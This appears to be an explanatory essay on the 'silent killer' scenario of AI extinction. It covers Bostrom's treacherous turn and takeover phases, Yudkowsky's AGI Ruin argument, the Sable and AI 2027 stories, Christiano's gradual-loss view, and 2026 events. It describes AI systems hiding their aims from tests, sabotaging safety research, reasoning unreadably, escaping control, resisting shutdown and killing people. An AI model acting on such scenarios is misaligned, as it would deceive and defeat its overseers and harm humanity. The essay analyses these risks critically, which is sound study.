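# The scenario in which AI kills everyone without warning, and the argument that it is one risk among many

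## What the silent killer scenario claims and where it came from

In the silent killer scenario, an advanced AI becomes far more capable than its overseers realise. It behaves well whenever they examine it, while secretly making preparations. Then, with no earlier attack to raise the alarm, it kills every human within a short time. "Silent killer" is an informal label with no agreed definition, and similar words sometimes refer to a different danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when journalists asked AI leaders in private which risk worries them most, almost all named a deadly pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. That fear concerns a person who uses an AI to make the pathogen, whereas in the silent killer scenario the AI acts without a human order.

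The story needs five separate claims to be true:

1. The AI's abilities or aims change without its overseers knowing.
2. The AI conceals the change, so that tests and everyday use give a reassuring picture.
3. It secretly gains the means to kill.
4. It kills everyone nearly at once, leaving no group of survivors able to respond.
5. It can carry on without people, who at present run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines on which any AI depends.

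Testing existing AI systems can give researchers some evidence on whether an AI could change unnoticed and hide the change. Evidence on whether anything could kill everyone, and whether machines could then maintain themselves, has to come from other fields, such as epidemiology and engineering.

The scenario requires all five claims to be true, so it can be no more likely than the least likely of them. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the scenario has about a one in three chance of happening (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That estimate is for this scenario, not for the overall risk that AI kills everyone. If the concealment failed but people saw the threat too late to act, everyone might still die, though not without warning. An AI that could not keep running without people might also kill them, by mistake or because it had no interest in its own survival.

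### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In most tellings the AI "adapts", and the word can stand for three quite different processes.

An AI may learn, from its training or its current situation, which behaviour leads to correction and when someone is watching, and act accordingly. Here the system itself does the concealing, and an investigator could in principle find traces of that in its reasoning. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) recounts a small example of disguise by AI. In May 2026, OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some of them posed as one of its administrators. Nobody knows why, so the case is weak evidence of any plan to mislead OpenAI.

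An AI may also improve itself. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement. It would explain how an AI could become more capable than its overseers realize. The process doesn't in itself involve concealment, and a company could watch all of it without understanding the result.

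Or training may select for systems that only look safe. People or programs grade a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make highly graded answers more likely. Over many rounds, this favours any model that passes the grading, including one that is dangerous only in circumstances the graders never tried. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, just as bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic without planning to.

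What counts as a safeguard depends on which of these processes someone has in mind. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of scheming might catch an AI that was studying its overseers, but it would miss a model that training had shaped to pass tests, because that model has no scheme to find. The processes can also combine. A self-improving AI might run its own training, and then the selection would also happen out of human sight.

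### The basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, though some definitions are broader. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that has warned of extinction for many years. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted much of the claim that such an AI could gain the means to kill. Under the narrower definition, proponents of the claim still have to show that intellectual superiority would give an AI physical power.

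An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. The system need not be malicious, and the aim may be trivial. For example, a chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned it high ratings is misaligned in a small way.

An instrumental goal is something useful for almost any final aim, such as staying in operation or gaining resources. An AI whose only aim is to route parcels cannot do so if it is switched off, and it can route more of them with more computers. The silent killer scenario relies heavily on this idea, which gives an AI a reason to remove people even if it does not hate them. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and prominent sceptic, replies that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless people program one in.

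Writers also use three terms for the outcome that differ in meaning. Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not count, because some 80 million would survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that an outcome as extreme as extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, which leaves deep uncertainty about its likelihood. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would qualify even if everyone lived. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die.

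These outcomes do not always occur together. If terrorists used an AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be extinction without a takeover. AI systems that permanently governed the world while people lived in comfort would have taken over without causing extinction, and whether that was an existential catastrophe would depend on what people could still do with their lives. The silent killer scenario involves both extinction and takeover. The popular term p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe, does not distinguish between these outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

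### From Bostrom's book to a bestseller

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. The present form of the scenario owes more to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," where an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on humans once it is strong enough to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, added the idea that everyone would die suddenly. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second.

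In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in the field. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction. A signer could have been thinking of a sudden killing by machines, a slow decline or a pandemic that people start, so the signatures lend no particular support to the silent killer scenario. Objections came within about a week. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for the signers and asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

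MIRI's researchers put the extinction case more strongly in 2025. Bensinger and colleagues wrote that human extinction is the expected outcome if people build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their argument has four steps: AI progress has no ceiling at the human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; and an AI that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal. None of these steps requires the AI to act in secret or kill everyone at the same time. The silent killer scenario is therefore one way the prediction could come true, and a person can accept the prediction while doubting the scenario.

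On 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published a book presenting the argument to the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was an immediate bestseller, and Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to an anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

### The resignation of September 2026

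A resignation brought the idea to a far larger audience. On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him, explained on PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) that Coxon had moved to Anthropic only a few months earlier. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

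Two senior employees still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His estimate was personal, not a company forecast, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, also wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that concern rises with seniority. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*,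 reported from the same thread that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

The three made slightly different claims. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, and Marks allowed for outcomes other than extinction. Retellings blurred these differences. For example, the blogger paddo (2026) changed Hubinger's figure to a chance of extinction "this decade" in *I Agree With Jacob*.

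All three were also reporting what people in the industry believe, and they are good witnesses to that. Another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. But the posts gave readers little with which to judge whether the belief is correct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon offered no proof and no specific examples. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* described the warnings as vague and impossible to validate, but also said it was reckless to dismiss people who work with models the public has not seen.

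Others suspected the motive behind such warnings. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the US president on AI, has argued that they hype AI companies' products and invite rules that favour those companies. That charge fits Coxon's resignation rather badly, because he was leaving the industry and, by paddo's account, left Anthropic before any of his shares had vested.

The story spread far more widely than earlier warnings had. PBS News Hour reported 70 million views on 9 September, Forlini more than 150 million a day later, and paddo 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, with much the same message, drew 6.1 million. Events of the preceding summer partly explain the difference. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that models under test had broken out of their testing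 environments and into real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lichtenberg also points to public anger over data centres and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible merely because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence for or against this one.

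Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reported, although he proposed pacing the work rather than halting it.

Coxon wrote in his posts that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything and to acquire real power and resources, but he did not say how they would kill people. He went further in interviews. On CNN he spoke of autonomous agents that break into critical infrastructure and produce biological weapons, according to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*. He also said that current models are not intelligent enough to cause extinction, and that the danger would follow from recursive self-improvement, possibly in the next year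 or two. Recursive self-improvement was also Hubinger's main worry, and he rated the risk from today's public models as low, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website. Ramkumar relayed a longer sequence to PBS News Hour, in which models train themselves, learn to reject human commands, come to direct drone swarms or robots, and might then decide that their objectives do not require people. Coxon likened the development of AI to "Terminator", according to CBS News's *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

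These accounts only partly match the silent killer scenario. They include an AI that outgrows its overseers' understanding and one that gains the means to kill, but not the long concealment or the killing of everyone at once. A war against drone swarms would also not be silent. Coxon described the Hugging Face attack as a "warning shot", a term for a visible but survivable AI disaster that alerts people to a larger danger. In the silent killer scenario, either there is no such warning or nobody learns enough from it.

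### Four positions

Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI hold that a misaligned superintelligence would hide its aims until it could win and would then kill everyone, quite possibly all at once. Others, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expect AI to take control first and perhaps leave some people alive. Christiano wrote that humanity would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence without better alignment and that "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A third group, including the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, holds that slow decline and people's misuse of AI are dangers comparable to a sudden attack by machines. Critics of the whole debate think extinction is too narrow a focus. Moody argues that talk of "rogue" AI obscures other important issues, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI*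 argues that human extinction has no base rate from which anyone could calculate its probability.

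## The case for a hidden build-up and a sudden killing

Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI hold the view closest to the silent killer scenario. They argue that an AI with almost any aim could achieve it more easily with people out of the way, and that an intelligent one would not start a fight until it was sure of winning. Many parts of this argument appear in Bostrom's book, published eight years before *AGI Ruin*.

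### Bostrom's takeover sequence

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that wants to take over a world in which it has no equal, and asks how it might go about it. He describes four phases:

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first human programmers do most of the work.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI overtakes its programmers at designing AI, and its ability soars.
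3. Covert preparation. The AI makes a long-term plan and hides how able it has become. If its makers keep it on an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it or breaks out. It then gathers money, computing power and some way of acting in the physical world, through machines it hijacks or people it pays.
4. Overt implementation. The AI is now so strong that it no longer needs secrecy. It may open this phase with a "strike" that kills all humans and destroys any automated systems that could oppose it intelligently.

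Bostrom credits a full superintelligence with six "superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. By his definition, an AI has the hacking superpower only if it is much better at hacking than the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have it at once. This definition makes the later phases easy to believe, perhaps too easy, because an AI that can out-plan and out-hack everyone else put together will obviously be hard to stop. The scenario therefore depends mainly on whether any AI would get that far ahead. Bostrom thinks one project probably would if the climb to superintelligence were fast or moderately fast, because nobody else would have time to catch up. If the climb were slow, several AIs might reach similar levels together, and the sequence could stall before the covert phase.

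He writes that the details are unknowable and serve only as illustration. He also allows that the AI might not strike at all. If it was sure people could not interfere, it might ignore them and start building. Within days or weeks it could cover the Earth's surface, in plain view, with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, and people would die because they had nowhere left to live.

### The treacherous turn

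During the covert phase, the AI's overseers would still be testing it, and the tests would go well. Bostrom leads up to this with an imagined history in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book. Driverless trucks crash and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents fall. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a general AI in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, and lets it out. The AI attacks once it is strong enough to win.

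The evidence in this story is genuine, but all of it comes from systems too weak to gain anything by turning on people. A short explainer, *Treacherous Turn*, attributes the change to incentives. A weak agent gets more of what it wants by cooperating and trading, and its operators could shut it down or alter its goals. Past a certain level of capability, it can take what it wants and resist its operators, though its aims may be the same as before.

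Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how little a good test result might then be worth. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has hostile aims. A harmless model would pass the safety tests 99% of the time, and a hostile one that was good at faking would pass 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only to about 19%:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.19

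If hostile models passed only half the time, a pass would lower the figure to about 11%. So a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as models get better at working out what the testers want to see.

Soares made a related point, which does not require the AI to fake anything, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The host, Spencer Greenberg, said that OpenAI's models had become far better behaved between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that this is predicted equally well by the theory that developers are learning to give AIs the right aims and by the theory that AIs have odd aims that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. He compared the AIs to early humans, whose taste for sweet and fatty food kept them healthy until they had the technology to make junk food. Before then, an observer could not have told whether they wanted health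 or sugar.

Soares thinks that only cases where the two theories predict different things can help decide between them, and he points to chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. When asked how to treat a person in that state, the same chatbot gives the right answer, but in an actual conversation it encourages the delusions. Such cases suggest that training leaves behind tendencies nobody chose, but they are much weaker evidence that those tendencies would become lethal in a more capable system.

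Some treacherous turns involve no long deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. Anyone who read its earlier reasoning would have found no plan to deceive. In another variant, an AI that does not mind being shut down malfunctions in a reassuring way so that engineers learn the wrong lesson and trust the next system too much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a treacherous turn broadly, as any case where a system appears aligned in training but reveals different priorities once it is in use and capable enough. This definition includes the electrode example.

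One objection is that this theory is unfalsifiable, because bad behaviour shows that an AI is dangerous, while good behaviour shows only that it may be biding its time. The objection is fair against anyone who treats good behaviour as evidence of bad intent. But the argument concerns only outward behaviour. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, or set tests that it does not recognise as tests, and those methods could in principle distinguish an honest model from one that is waiting for a chance to act.

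### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

While Bostrom wrote mostly about what could happen, Yudkowsky thinks it will happen on anything like the present course. In *AGI Ruin* he sets a very low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful and useful AI that had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks a safe superintelligence is possible, and writes that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he argues that they will have to use present methods and get it right the first time.

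The first three points on his list hold the core of the argument. Written out as premises, together with a fourth that much of the rest of the list defends, it runs as follows:

1. AI ability does not stop at the human level, and it may pass that level too quickly for people to react.
2. A sufficiently capable AI with even a modest channel to the outside world could gain overwhelming power that did not depend on human infrastructure.
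3. Once an AI is that capable, a serious failure kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it and try again.
4. With present methods, an AI that capable would almost certainly have aims that leave no room for people.
5. Therefore, if developers build such an AI with present methods, almost certainly everyone dies.

Yudkowsky argues that ability does not stop at the human level, and cites AlphaZero, a program that overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. This is good evidence that human performance is not a ceiling, but weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve in other fields, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play it millions of times, whereas a chemist has to wait for each experiment to finish. Yudkowsky answers that a better mind would need fewer experiments. In theory, each yes-or-no observation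 can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 well-chosen observations could pick out the right hypothesis from a million. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, but the theoretical limit is far above what human scientists achieve.

The claim about a modest channel answers a common doubt, that an AI is stuck inside a computer. A listener raised this doubt in a podcast question session, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. Yudkowsky asked the audience to picture a civilisation of a billion copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking 10,000 times faster than humans and connected to the internet. He said they would probably begin by getting people to do things for them, since plenty would be glad to help. But people would seem unbearably slow to them, so they would soon build their own machines, and could do so without telling anyone.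 When one of the hosts objected that present-day robots are not good enough, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would invent what it needed, just as humans outdid chimpanzees by inventing things no chimpanzee could have conceived of, rather than by making cleverer use of grass and trees.

In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, an AI goes online and uses an unwitting human helper to turn made-to-order biological material into microscopic machines, which multiply, spread unseen around the world and kill everyone at a set time. He calls this his "lower-bound model" because the best plan a superintelligence could find must be at least as good as any plan a human has already thought of. If the human plan would work, the AI could win, but it would probably do so in some other way, so the story is not a forecast. Bostrom retold an earlier version in his book and added that, because a person made it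 up, it requires no more than human planning ability.

This reasoning is valid, but the lower bound depends on the example that sets it. If nobody could build such machines, or if even a superintelligence would need decades of trial and error to build them, the example would establish nothing and its defenders would have to find another. Yudkowsky recalls that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard less of this after the program AlphaFold 2 appeared. That is a fair point, but protein folding was one obstacle among several, and predicting a protein's shape is far short of designing a working factory out of proteins.

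Yudkowsky's line about everyone falling dead "within the same second" comes just after this illustration. In context, it describes how complete the defeat would be. It does not commit him to everyone dying at the same instant, though the illustration ends more or less that way.

The claim that nobody gets a second attempt best explains why there would be no useful warning. Engineers normally learn from failure, and Yudkowsky grants that they can learn a good deal from weaker AIs. But some problems may appear only in stronger ones. For example, an AI cannot seriously consider overpowering its makers until it is able to. Researchers can simulate that choice for a weaker AI and train it to choose well, but he expects the training to have a shallow effect that would fail when the choice was real. He also expects many such problems to appear at about the same time, after a sharp jump in ability.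 He thinks one careful company could not avoid this by holding back, because about two years after the leader is able to destroy the world, five others will be too.

Much of this argument depends on a sharp jump in AI ability. If ability rises gradually, some AIs may try to seize power when they can do damage but cannot yet win. People would then get some of the practice that Yudkowsky expects them to lack.

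### Why strike suddenly, and why kill anyone

An AI able to defeat humanity would still have to choose when to act. An open struggle would give people time to cut off power, destroy computing centres or build a rival AI, and they would learn something from each failed takeover attempt. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky describes Bostrom's imagined AI as avoiding any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. In Yudkowsky's account, the AI considers whether another month of growing and learning might change its plan, and it acts once the chance of that is too small to justify waiting.

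Waiting is also risky for the AI, because each month its overseers might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer model, or another company's AI might act first. An AI facing replacement next week might prefer a poor chance of winning to none. The argument for patience is therefore strongest for an AI that expects to be safe from these threats, or one that expects its successor to share its aims. A less secure AI might move too early and fail in public.

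The argument that an AI would kill people begins with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Its intelligence would not make it care about people. Whatever its final goal, it would have resources and safety from interference as instrumental goals, and people affect both. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that restates Bostrom's case step by step, says people are relevant to resources both because they are made of material the AI could use and because they use up material it wants.

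People could also be opponents, who might switch the AI off or build another superintelligence with different aims. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky extends this argument to an AI that cares only about its reward signal, the score that training taught it to pursue. Even that AI would have a motive to kill everyone before they knew they were in a battle, because it could then control the signal for ever. Finally, people might die as a side effect, as they do when Bostrom's AI builds over the whole planet. Soares told Clearer Thinking that this tends to happen when something powerful uses the world's resources for its own ends and does not care about people at all.

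These motives would lead an AI to kill in different ways. Only fear of opposition gives it a reason for secrecy and speed. An AI that was indifferent to people and killed them as a side effect of building things would not need to surprise them, and they might watch the construction for weeks before it killed them. The silent killer scenario therefore requires a fairly specific kind of AI, one strong enough to kill everyone but still worried enough about people to hide its plans. This combination is more plausible if people might build a rival superintelligence, since an AI with nothing to fear from human weapons could still fear a second AI.

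Ryan Sean Adams, the other Bankless host, asked why a superintelligence would not simply leave Earth and let people be. Yudkowsky answered that it could if it wanted to, but that otherwise it would gain a slight head start in colonising the universe by first using all the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface. Adams said that humans disregard animals' interests without wiping out most animals. Yudkowsky replied that people keep cows partly because they cannot yet make meat out of grass, whereas a superintelligence could design something better than a cow, or a person, from scratch.

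He agreed that a tiny amount of concern for people would be enough to save them. But he thinks getting an AI to care a little is as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of it. The comparison holds only if concern for people is a single complex thing that an AI either has or lacks, and those who expect some people to survive have good reason to question whether it is.

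### Two worked stories

Two long narratives carry the argument through to the end. Neither finishes quite as the "same second" line would lead a reader to expect.

The first takes up the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics, using an enormous number of chips. Sable reasons in strings of numbers that its makers cannot read. While working, it recognises that it has aims of its own and finds a way to keep later training from removing them. After Galvanic deploys it, Sable copies itself outside the company's control, obtains money and computers, and recruits human helpers, many of whom do not know what they are working for.

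At first Sable does not try to make itself much more intelligent, because it cannot be sure that a smarter version would share its aims. It then secretly starts an epidemic that kills a great many people and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and labour. Robots and computing centres multiply to replace the lost workers. Later Sable solves this alignment problem, becomes superintelligent and develops far more powerful technology. The last people die as its industry makes the planet uninhabitable. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one path among many.

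In this story the deaths come in stages, and Sable spares people at first because it still needs them. Everyone can see the epidemic, but they do not know who caused it. The final deaths are closer to Bostrom's ending, in which the AI's construction projects kill people, than to a strike.

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell the second story in *AI 2027*, which they describe as an attempt at prediction, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and later added a more hopeful one. The title gives the year they thought most likely, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

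Agent-4, the main AI in the story, belongs to a fictional company called OpenBrain. It quietly does poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Unlike Sable, Agent-4 gets caught. Researchers find that adding random noise to copies of it improves their work on some safety tasks, as though the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover suspiciously often. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, so an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

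In *AI 2027*, everything appears to go well for the next two years. American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace between their governments, and robots take over most of the economy. By 2029, most people live on a luxurious basic income or go through the motions of a job. They know that the AIs could overpower them, but they trust the AIs more with each week that passes without treachery. In 2030 the AI finds people an obstacle to its expansion. It kills nearly all of them within hours with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, explains that the date is 2030 because AI would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

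Of the two, this killing is much closer to the "same second" picture, but the build-up happens in full view. Anyone can see the robot factories, and governments have approved them. Only the AI's intention is hidden, and even that has been reported in the newspapers, so people in this story are warned and go on anyway. By the time the AI kills anyone, it has been in control for a good while, so the killing plays no part in how it gains control.

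AI Impacts observes that if everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too. In both stories, the AIs, Sable and Agent-5, avoid this by keeping enough people alive until machines can replace them. This delay gives people more time to notice what is happening, or to act on what they have already noticed.

Both stories also give the AI thoughts that people cannot read. In *AI 2027*, the model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of written words. This technique, called neuralese, could carry more than 1,000 times as much information. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no leading company had yet used it in its best models. They added that if the AIs that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment far more easily and the story would be considerably more optimistic. Both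 plots therefore depend in good part on a design choice that AI companies can influence.

### What the case rests on, and the chess analogy

The argument depends most on the step from intelligence to power. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to a human what a human is to a mouse, but it might also be what an elephant is to a mouse, much larger but not in charge.

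The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* adds that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean different things: sometimes the whole range of human mental abilities, sometimes a single measurable quantity like IQ, and sometimes skill at prediction and planning. Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. Human dominance, for instance, owes a lot to language and shared knowledge as well as to planning. A member of the reading group similarly argued that people 20,000 years ago had little of our power, and that the rise since then came from accumulated culture. But an AI trained on humanity's writings starts with much of that culture, which weakens the sceptics' argument.

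The case also depends on an AI being able to turn internet access into physical power quickly and in ways that are hard to detect, and on overseers who either miss the danger or, as in *AI 2027*, fail to act on it. It depends less on the claim that AI can surpass human ability, since Davis's objection would stand even if that claim were true.

Sceptics often ask defenders of the scenario to name the exact method the AI would use. Defenders usually reply that a beginner playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be certain of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves would play as well as Stockfish. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same comparison when their story reaches AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, but they still give details, because they think the project would lose much of its value if they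 only claimed that the AI would find a way. The chess comparison is a reasonable reply to the demand for an exact method, because refuting one method does not show that there are no others.

The chess analogy is weaker as a reason to expect humanity's defeat. People are confident that Stockfish would win because it has a long record of beating them, and no superintelligence has such a record against civilisations. Chess players also normally start with equal pieces, but the stronger player loses if given a large enough handicap. Humanity would start with the power stations, factories, weapons and the computers on which the AI runs.

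Yudkowsky has anticipated part of this. In *AGI Ruin* he accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at something as simple as noughts and crosses, but he expects it to win in complicated fields that people understand poorly, above all the human mind. He thinks we could see its methods there and still not understand why they worked, just as someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and not see why the air came out cold. That seems right about persuasion and perhaps about hacking, but less clearly right about mining, manufacturing and transport, where even a perfect plan takes time to carry out. We therefore need facts about each field to judge how far the chess analogy holds there.

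People could be sure of losing to an AI without knowing how they would lose. A strong chess player often wins slowly and in plain sight, and the game can end with most of the loser's pieces still on the board.

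## The case that AI would take control first and might not kill everyone

Some researchers who take the risk of an AI takeover very seriously expect humanity to lose control gradually. They doubt that one hidden AI would defeat humanity in a single blow, or that everyone would die. Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He wrote that failure would probably not match the stereotype, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers the world.

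### Many systems and growing dependence

In Christiano's account, the problem starts with goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well only when someone can quickly check the result. An AI that manages a police force might learn to reduce the number of reported crimes by discouraging people from reporting them. People would notice and correct some of these failures, until the systems became too complicated to correct without more AI of the same kind. Christiano thinks people could slowly lose any real say over their future this way, which he calls "going out with a whimper".

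The same conditions could lead to a faster ending. Training favours whatever scores well, and an AI that wanted influence for its own sake would score well because doing good work would help it gain influence. If overseers then gave more responsibility to the systems that seemed most trustworthy, the best strategy for an influence-seeking AI would be to seem trustworthy. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. They might be common, since many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might acquire the intended goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

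For years these AIs would mostly do useful work, though now and then one would fail badly in public. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law-enforcement system might defend itself when officials tried to shut it down. People would deal with each case and go on automating the economy, the government and the army, until the world could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and AIs that had cooperated until then would gain more by securing their own position in the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate. Christiano thinks the main difference from an ordinary disaster is that people would be left with powerful influence-seeking systems they could not get rid of.

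He also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same machinery.

One reviewer of the essay described this as a treacherous turn that happens piecemeal, in many systems across society. No single AI has to keep a secret for years. People could know that some of their systems were untrustworthy without knowing which ones, or could find them too expensive to replace. The end might still come quickly. Christiano adds that if AI improved fast enough, the whole process would happen inside one laboratory, and he would expect something closer to the stereotype. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore about how fast AI will improve.

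### Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin"

Christiano conceded much of Yudkowsky's list in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup" that people had little opportunity to resist. He thinks less than a year might pass between AI only doing research and AI controlling everything, including killer robots. He also thinks humanity would have very little chance of staying in control if extremely powerful misaligned AIs were already running on a server farm.

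Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can easily build microscopic machines and overpower everyone. Christiano's main objection is that he expects somewhat weaker AIs to exist first. By the time the stronger AI arrived, the weaker ones would either have killed people in more boring ways or have advanced human technology so far that the stronger AI no longer had such a lead.

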